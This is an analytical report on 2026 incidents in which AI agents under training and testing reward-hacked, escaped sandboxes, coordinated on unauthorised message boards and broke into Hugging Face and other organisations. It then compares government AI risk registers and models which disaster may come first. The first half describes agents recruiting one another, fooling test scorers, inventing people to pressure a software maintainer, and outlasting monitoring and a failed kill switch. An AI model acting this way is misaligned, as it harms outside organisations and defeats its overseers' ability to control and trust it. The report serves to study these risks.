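Developers train agents by giving them tasks and rewarding success, which is often judged by an automatic check. If the check looks only at the result, an agent that uses a forbidden method earns the same reward and becomes more likely to use such methods again. Researchers call this reward hacking. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator rights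 on the machine and used them to change it. Training rewarded agents in cases like this one, and OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

Tasks that an agent can't complete honestly make the problem worse. In the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where many were looking for ways to cheat. Agents that could work longer were also more likely to join the board. A person might give up on a hopeless task and tell the boss, but developers train agents to persist because that makes them useful on long jobs.

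Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company rewarded a model for cheating by training it on 80 of the company's own training exercises that allowed it. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems to get a high score. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. Another language model simulated every computer under attack, so the experiment is evidence that the model would attempt such attacks, but it doesn't show whether they would succeed against real systems.

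Agents can also draw one another into cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traces how this happened in July. One agent set up a message board to ask for help with an impossible task, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. They soon found a way to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. As the attack on Hugging Face accelerated, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. All these agents were already using an unauthorised board, so agents in general may be harder to recruit.

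This affects risk estimates. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying something forbidden. On average, one will. If the rest can communicate with it and are as willing to join in as the agents on the message board were, hundreds may follow. Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a company, but in July agents went from cheating to attacking within days. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned about swarms of agents.

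### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, the trouble began two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training with no internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried to reach the internet and failed, but left a file in a software store that many agents shared. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note there asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet, partly with information from the notes, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity.

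In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents got out again the next day. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. They ran their own code in 41 parts of the system that serves its datasets, obtained login details and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private collections of code. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or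 roughly one every 12 seconds.

The outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

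*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) called the incident "unprecedented" in its first public statement, on 21 July. Two days later, it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but staff found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

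### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open, so the models reached those systems without forcing their way out.

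The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but kept going. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and gave it access to a security company.
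- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

AISI found similar behaviour in its own test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, across seven models, that were meant to compare an existing practice network with a new one. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations.

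Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. These shares aren't a good estimate of how often separate agents would misbehave, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and materials it had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI received its first alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It stopped the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but agents also overstepped when they had what they needed for the task.

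AISI's rate of one run in 12 is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500. The two rates come from very different tests. Every AISI agent had an open connection, and Anthropic counted only actual break-ins. Neither rate is an estimate for agents in ordinary use.

On 6 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had also misbehaved during a test (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported that the model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Irregular, the outside firm that ran Anthropic's tests, had also worked on Meta's test.

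On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing frontier training efforts and moving resources to safety. More of its agents' earlier behaviour became public in September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they had used the wiki as a message board. They had also communicated through more than ten other websites. *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, in the Express Tribune, described this as closer to spam than to hacking.

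On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that agents gathering information from American government websites had exceeded their instructions. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that agents found access keys for Department of Education data in one case and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online in another.

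Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour, found two failed hacking attempts, one on a Department of Education site and one on Canada's national library and archives. It didn't confidently attribute the Canadian attempt to OpenAI's agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

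Hours after its disclosure, OpenAI announced another pause in training. On 20 September an agent in training had got past the company's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Within 15 minutes a monitoring system raised an alarm, which reached reviewers three minutes later (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

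One case involved a small model working outside a hacking test. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The site marked the tip as spam.

### How far these events were from a disaster

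Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, classify losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, while persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
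- A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

They put the boundary between the first two at $1.4 billion, which is the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The events of 2026 were all deviations, since nobody has reported losses close to that amount.

Stix and colleagues convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100 to compare events of very different sizes. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the cost, divided by the logarithm of $550 trillion, their figure for the worst outcomes. The table applies this formula to several amounts, the first of which is an invented figure for the cost of investigating and cleaning up a break-in.

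| Event | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in with an expensive clean-up (invented) | $10 million | 47 |
| Boundary of a bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| Cheapest scenario that Stix and colleagues plotted | $30 billion | 71 |
| LEAP's damage threshold | $100 billion | 75 |
| Human extinction | $550 trillion | 100 |

The damage from the invented break-in would have to grow 140-fold to reach the boundary and 10,000-fold to reach LEAP's threshold. The break-in looks fairly close to the boundary because the scale is logarithmic, which fits extinction and a data leak on one chart but makes small events look nearer to disaster than they are.

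The chart also can't show persistence separately, because Stix and colleagues found it too hard to estimate from the scenarios and used the same economic figure for both axes. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards for about two months while doing little damage. A separate measure of persistence would rate that much higher than a costly incident that lasted one afternoon, and it might be the better warning of what could come later.

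Whether these events were losses of control depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for AI models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could cover an agent that cheats on a test. The International AI Safety Report's definition also requires there to be no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI had such a path throughout these events, although for more than a week it didn't know it needed to regain control.

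### From a break-in to a disaster

To cause a disaster, the agents would first have needed access to something like a hospital network, a payment system or a water company. They broke into a service for software developers, where a few days of disruption would be unlikely to kill anyone. Agents could reach a more critical system unintentionally, through a shared supplier. Mythos 5 didn't know the security company existed, and reached it only because the company's scanner had installed the model's package.

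An agent also wouldn't have to intend any damage. OpenAI's software store crashed on 4 July as a side effect of heavy traffic from agents. If agents looking for test answers caused a similar crash at a company that dispatches ambulances for several large cities, people could die before staff restored the service. This seems a more plausible first disaster than a deliberate attack by an AI system on humanity, because the agents would need no aims beyond those they already had in July.

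The harm would also have to last. Activity at Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, partly because many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. But the message board preserved their work, and the agent that started it had passed its findings to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. A group can therefore pursue a project for longer than any of its members runs.

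Agents would need their own resources to keep running after their developer cut them off. They would have to copy their model to other computers, find powerful chips to run it on and probably pay for them. There is little sign of this so far. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself elsewhere in the incidents it found. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, it tried several ways of getting the money for one and failed, though it later found an email provider that didn't require one.

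Finally, people would have to fail to shut the agents down. In July OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it understood what they were doing, but that took 12 days from their escape on 8 July. It has since built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Someone must still notice the problem and give the order, which the staff on call in June did not do.

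Shutdown could also become harder simply because people depend on the agents. If a hospital relied on agents to schedule operations and order medicines, switching them all off might endanger patients, so managers might wait for more evidence before doing it. Stix and colleagues advise operators to give an agent only the access its task requires, but they expect commercial and strategic pressure to push companies to give agents more access and use them in more critical places.

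### Poor test security or a growing danger

Sceptics blame the companies' security more than their models. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's answers revealed "significant security errors", including improper isolation of its tests. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was surprised that the companies hadn't monitored the agents in real time. Anthropic judged its first three incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but a month later it also named alignment problems.

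OpenAI had also removed some safeguards and asked its models to hack, so it isn't very surprising that they did. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) that the disclosure suits OpenAI's need to raise money. That is more reason to discount the company's choice of words than to doubt the events, because Hugging Face detected the attack independently and outside investigators read more than 1,000 of the agents' transcripts.

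OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside the test. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But even a small rate can produce many incidents if companies run enough agents. At Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006, 100 million runs would produce about 4,300 break-ins, and a hundredfold reduction would leave 43. The true number should be lower because most agents aren't given hacking tasks, but nobody has published a reliable rate for ordinary work.

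The number of disclosures since July, which some people cite as a sign of growing danger, is weak evidence that incidents are becoming more frequent. Companies began searching their old records only after the Hugging Face incident, and some of the cases they found dated from April and May. A fairer comparison would need the same monitoring and the same kinds of test over time.

The evidence of rising capability is better. OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws, and hundreds of them coordinated an attack over several days. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. AISI had never seen agents try to deceive real people in this way without prompting. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the Hugging Face attack already a warning shot.

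Monitoring has improved as well. OpenAI needed 12 days to trace the July attack to its own models, but its system detected the September escape within 15 minutes. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Few other organisations can monitor their agents as closely as OpenAI can. If downloadable models continue to trail the best models by six or seven months in hacking ability, as Epoch AI estimates, they could match GPT-5.6 Sol by early 2027. Anyone could then run similar agents without OpenAI's safeguards. A small company that did so might not notice an escape until the victim reported it.

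## How governments and international bodies rank the dangers

Official assessments of AI risk rarely include a prediction of which kind of disaster will come first. Governments use these assessments to decide what to prepare for, what companies must test and which adversaries to watch. Several of the best-known assessments list dangers without ranking them.

### Lists, tests and threat assessments

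In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts summarise the evidence on general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for this series of reports. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

The report groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy. A malfunction can be a system that fails or one that operates outside its intended limits, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report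 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so the category covers both accidents and misalignment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess their most advanced models for four "systemic risks", which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Each company estimates how likely and how severe the harm from its own model would be. The code doesn't rank the four risks by likelihood.

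China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers faults in the technology itself as well as harm from its use. The 2024 version already named cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, wrong decisions by AI in energy, finance and transport, and AI that people can no longer control. The framework lists these dangers but does not predict which will come first.

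Britain's AI Security Institute measures what AI models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), still the latest edition, presents results from two years of tests. The tests cover cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Their success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

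The second increase is larger, but this doesn't show that a runaway agent will come before a cyberattack, because the tests differ in difficulty and neither measures whether anybody has the motive or opportunity to cause harm. The results also go out of date quickly. By the time AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

American intelligence agencies concentrate on adversaries. In March, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) warned in its annual threat assessment that both states and other groups can strike the United States directly. WaterISAC's *The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment*, a summary for water companies, reports that the assessment calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American infrastructure networks and describes ransomware gangs and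 other non-state groups as increasingly aggressive. The assessment ranks attackers rather than disasters, so a faulty software update, which has no adversary behind it, would probably fall outside its scope.

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which the Department of Homeland Security commissioned to meet a legal requirement, compares six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. It finds that the first four are becoming more dangerous or probably will within a decade. But it concerns events large enough to set back civilisation worldwide, and the first AI-caused disaster could kill 60,000 people without coming near that threshold.

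The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks global risks by severity, based on a survey. Respondents placed harmful outcomes of AI 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten. That category combines very different harms, including lost jobs.

### How a risk register scores a danger

A risk register comes closest to giving each danger a probability and a date. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It includes 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

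Officials first describe a "reasonable worst case" for each risk, the worst plausible version of that risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, they use data, models and expert judgement. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the target's vulnerability.

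Officials also score the scenario's impact in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine the scores into one number. Experts from inside and outside government then challenge the results. The table shows part of the scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
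| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The labels for these numbers can mislead. The register's guide calls a 5–25% likelihood "high", while British intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely" on their own scale. Both labels make sense in context, because even the register's top likelihood score starts at 25%.

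### Why the top of the chart need not come first

Suppose officials estimate a 3% chance in the next two years of a biological attack that kills 5,000 people, and a 20% chance of a cyberattack that kills 100. If they measure impact only by deaths, the biological attack scores 3 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and the cyberattack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Many organisations multiply the two scores, which gives 15 for the biological attack and 12 for the cyberattack.

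Ranking the biological attack higher makes sense if the aim is to save lives, because its expected death toll over the two years is 150, compared with 20 for the cyberattack. But if the risks stay constant, the cyberattack is about seven times as likely to happen first.

The multiplied scores also understate the difference between the two dangers. Each step on the likelihood and deaths scales is roughly a fivefold increase, so a score of 15 looks only slightly worse than 12 even though the expected deaths differ by a factor of 7.5.

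The British register's likelihood scores are even harder to read as an order of events because they cover different periods. Officials assess attacks over two years, because such threats change quickly, and accidents over five. In the 2026 edition, cyberattacks on infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure", such as a faulty update that disables computers across the country, both score 4 for likelihood. If each had a 15% chance in its own period, the cyberattack would have about an 8% chance per year and the digital failure about 3%. The cyberattack would be more likely to come first, although the digital failure is higher on the chart because its impact score is 4 and the cyberattack's is 3.

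That order is uncertain because the bands are wide. A digital failure with a 25% chance over five years would be more likely in any one year than a cyberattack with a 5% chance over two. The government's uncertainty range for the digital failure runs from 1% to above 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

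The magazine also reports that a new scenario, a cyberattack on a water company's control systems, has a 5–25% likelihood and a "moderate" impact. It explains "moderate" as up to 200 deaths, a range that includes LEAP's threshold of 50. But the impact score combines seven kinds of harm, so a moderate score doesn't mean that officials expect dozens of deaths. The scenario also doesn't require AI.

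### Where the lists agree

The table compares five of the documents. It leaves out AISI's report, which scores AI abilities, and the American intelligence assessment, which describes cyber threats by attacker. The percentages in the last column refer to the British register's scenarios, whatever their cause.

| Danger | International report | EU code | China's framework | RAND | UK register, 2026 |
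|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Not one of the six | 5–25% in two years, moderate |
| Biological or chemical attack | Listed | Listed | Listed | Severe pandemics | Catastrophic, for the largest CBRN attacks |
| Accidental failure | Listed as unreliability | Not one of the four | Listed | Not one of the six | 5–25% in five years, significant (digital failure) |
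| Military accident | No category | Not one of the four | No category | Nuclear war | 1–5%, significant (nuclear miscalculation abroad) |
| Financial failure | No category | Not one of the four | Errors by AI in finance | Not one of the six | Above 25% in five years, moderate (technical failure of market systems, 2025 edition) |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed | Listed | AI in general | In a separate AI register |
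| Role of AI | Separate subject | Separate subject | Separate subject | Separate risk that also worsens others | Long-term risk that worsens others |

All three AI-specific lists include both cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The pairing goes back at least to the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, which named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The later lists are not fully independent, because the Bletchley governments commissioned the international report and many of the same specialists advise several governments.

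There are also practical reasons for pairing the two dangers, though they have little to do with which kind of disaster will come first. An institute can test a model's hacking ability or knowledge of virology before release, but it can't test in advance whether hundreds of hospitals will install the model badly. Both dangers involve an identifiable offender, and governments already had laws and agencies to deal with hackers and weapons makers.

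Biology's high place in the British register is even weaker evidence for an early AI-assisted attack. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) states that biological risks "regularly top" the register, but the top risk is a pandemic of any origin. The register's 2026 edition gives it a 5–25% likelihood and a catastrophic impact, in a scenario where up to half the population falls ill. The 2023 edition rated a large CBRN attack as equally catastrophic but only 1–5% likely, as The Record reported. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks* states that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles or homemade bombs.

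Some officials give a date for cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in late 2026, in *Cyber chief*, that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Andrew Bailey, writing to the G20 for the Financial Stability Board, called AI's effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern for finance. These warnings support forecasters who expect a cyberattack to come first, and do so more directly than any position on a chart. But an attack on infrastructure could fail, or succeed without killing anyone, and the NCSC's job is to get organisations to spend more on security.

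### Why accidents and military errors get less attention

Emergency planners often have no reason to record whether AI caused an accident. The 2025 British register describes its risks as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. If a city loses its water, officials need tankers and bottled water whether a storm, a hacker or an AI controller stopped the pumps. An AI-written update that disabled computers nationwide would therefore fall under "digital resilience failure", as would one written by a person.

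This is sensible for planners, but it makes AI accidents look rarer in official lists than in forecasts. AI-introduced errors in infrastructure were one of the two most common answers from LEAP's respondents, yet the British register has no separate entry for them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to the 2023 edition partly because it left AI out of the acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response, even though AI could make accidents worse.

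The British government instead classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure like climate change. Its *Chronic risks analysis* covers 26 such risks. Departments must now show how each chronic risk could worsen the acute risks they are responsible for, and the 2026 guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. But this doesn't show how much of a 5–25% likelihood is due to AI, which anyone predicting the first AI-caused disaster would need to know.

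The EU code leaves out accidents for a different reason. It places duties on the companies that develop models, while an accident at a power station depends heavily on how the operator uses the model. The EU's AI Act deals with that separately by setting stricter rules for AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure.

Governments and international bodies say little about military AI, in large part because of legal limits. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because EU treaties leave national security to member states. Intelligence agencies study armed forces, but mainly those of other countries, so an assessment of threats to the United States wouldn't normally list an American missile strike on a foreign school, whatever part AI had in choosing the target.

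The British register includes a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies, with a 1–5% likelihood and a significant impact. The government says it doesn't publish some highly sensitive risks individually, so its private assessment may go further. The World Economic Forum has no such restrictions, and its report discusses military uses of AI. The specialists in the Delphi study also put national security among the three most vulnerable sectors, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The limited attention to military accidents in official lists of AI risks is therefore poor evidence that such accidents are unlikely.

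### How loss of control entered official lists

Scientists and diplomats put loss of control on official lists of AI dangers before any major incident had occurred. The Bletchley declaration referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China's framework included loss of control in 2024, and the EU made it one of its four systemic risks in 2025. The international report of February 2026 concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

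That judgement still holds, at least formally, after the break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the report reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The same month, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gave assessing loss-of-control risk its own section, alongside general tests of AI systems.

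Britain has kept loss of control of AI out of its main risk register. In February, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include it. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the technology department already had a separate AI risk register covering loss-of-control scenarios. The guide to the July edition describes new entries for cyberattacks, digital failures and interference in democracy, but none for loss of control. The government published it a week before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

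The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian study in which 64 experts used the British method to assess five AI threats over five years. The experts gave wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and weapons design, a 40–50% chance of causing at least moderate harm, and loss of control a 10–20% chance. On this basis, the article calls loss of control comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

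The comparison of likelihoods is unfair because the two estimates cover harms of very different sizes. The Australian experts estimated the chance of harm that causes more than nine deaths or $20 million in costs, while the British figure is the chance of a pandemic that could make half the population ill. A loss of control that killed ten people would count towards the Australian estimate, but an outbreak that killed ten people would fall far short of the British threshold. The Australian assessment also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same category, as the Delphi study does.

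Official language has become stronger since the summer. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't a risk assessment and gives no probabilities, but its publication in such an authoritative journal suggests that senior Chinese officials, too, are concerned about loss of control.

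### Whether agencies rank what they already manage

Agencies might give the highest rank to the dangers they already have staff for. The British method allows this because each department owns certain risks and scores them itself. A department could exaggerate a risk to protect its budget, and a danger that no department owns might be left off the chart. The Strategist makes a similar complaint about Australia, where separate regulators handle AI in medicine and aviation but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI.

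Ownership can help explain which risks reach the register, but it doesn't explain their order. Every risk in the register has an owner, even the plant-killing bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa*, which had the lowest impact score in the 2025 edition. Britain has had an institute studying advanced AI since 2023, but that did not put loss of control over AI on the main register. In another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in March that many experts took the possibility of losing control seriously, and he described the institute's research.

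Recent events seem to matter more. The government added the digital failure after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and the water cyberattack after reported attacks on the water sector. It also revised its assessment of a national blackout using lessons from the 2025 power failure in Spain and Portugal. The digital failure took two years to get its own entry. At that pace, the agent break-ins of 2026 wouldn't lead to one until 2028, so the absence of loss of control from the main register is weak evidence of how likely officials now think it is.

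## What decides which kind of disaster comes first

To predict which disaster will come first, a forecaster has to estimate a hazard rate for each kind: the chance per year that it happens, given that none has happened yet. People who name different disasters mostly disagree about six things that determine these rates:

- how many people want to cause the harm
- how widely AI is deployed where the harm would occur
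- how many steps still need physical work or practised skill
- how fast defenders adapt
- how often smaller failures occur
- how heavy the tail of losses is, meaning how slowly events become rarer as they get larger

They may also be using different thresholds, time spans or definitions of causation, and could then give different answers even if they agree about everything on the list.

### Dividing up the risk

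Suppose that only two kinds of disaster are possible, a cyberattack with a rate of 2% a year and an accident with a rate of 1%. The cyberattack is always twice as likely to happen next, so it has a two-in-three chance of coming first. With any number of kinds, as long as the rates (λ) stay constant, the chance that kind i comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates:

P(i first) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

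The sum of the rates at which each kind of disaster occurs determines how soon the first one is likely, and the ratios between those rates determine each kind's chance of being first. If better AI models doubled every rate, the first disaster would probably come sooner, but each kind's chance of being first would stay the same.

LEAP's forecasts give a rough value for the sum. The median expert gives a 62% chance of a disaster by 2050, and a quarter of that falls by 2031, so the chance of a disaster by the end of 2031 is 15.5%. The survey closed in June 2026, about 5.5 years before the end of 2031, so the constant rate that gives this chance is −ln(1 − 0.155) / 5.5, or about 3.1% a year.

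The result is rough, because the median expert on one question may be far from the median on the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's wording also leaves some doubt about whether the one-in-four figure assumes that a disaster happens by 2050. If it doesn't, the rate is about 5.2%.

LEAP's published summary doesn't give a separate rate for each kind of disaster, so the rates in this table are invented. The rates for the lower threshold add up to 3.1% and roughly follow the order in which LEAP's forecasters mentioned the dangers.

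| Kind of disaster | Yearly rate, at least 50 deaths or $100 billion | Chance of coming first | Yearly rate, over 10,000 deaths | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1.2% | 39% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Accidental failure | 0.9% | 29% | 0.005% | 5% |
| Military accident | 0.5% | 16% | 0.03% | 30% |
| Agents beyond control | 0.2% | 6% | 0.005% | 5% |
| Financial failure | 0.2% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
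| Biological attack | 0.1% | 3% | 0.05% | 50% |

At the lower threshold a cyberattack is the best single guess, but it is still more likely than not that something else comes first.

Medical statisticians use the same method, called competing risks, when several things can happen to a patient. *Cause-specific hazards of antiretroviral therapy programmatic adherence, defaulting and mortality* applies it to HIV patients, who may die or drop out of treatment. The method can show which event is likely to come first even if the causes are related, but it can't usually show what would happen if one cause disappeared, because that requires assuming the causes are independent. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* describes that assumption as unreasonable in many situations. It would be unreasonable here too, because better hacking ability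 raises the rates of both cyberattacks and runaway agents. A government that made hospitals and power companies much harder to break into would lower both rates.

### How a higher threshold changes the order

Biological attacks move from last place to first when the threshold rises to 10,000 deaths. Two people who accept every number in the table could still disagree about what will come first, one saying a cyberattack and the other a biological attack, because they use different thresholds.

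The order changes because some kinds of event become rarer with size much faster than others. Statisticians often describe this with a power law. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the simplest version, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (θ/x)^α, where θ is the smallest loss counted and α measures how quickly large losses become rare. Raising x tenfold divides this chance by 10^α. The paper cites estimates of α below 1 for deaths in pandemics and of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which would make cyber losses ten times as large only four or five times as rare. When α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Real losses have a limit, but one huge event can still outweigh all the earlier ones, so past averages are a poor guide.

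Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 10,000 divides the cyberattack rate in the table by 120 but only halves the biological rate. The biological figure assumes that half of the attacks that kill 50 people go on to kill more than 10,000, which is plausible only for contagious pathogens. If one in five did, the biological rate would be 0.02%, and a military disaster would be the most likely to come first, with a 43% chance against 29% for a biological attack.

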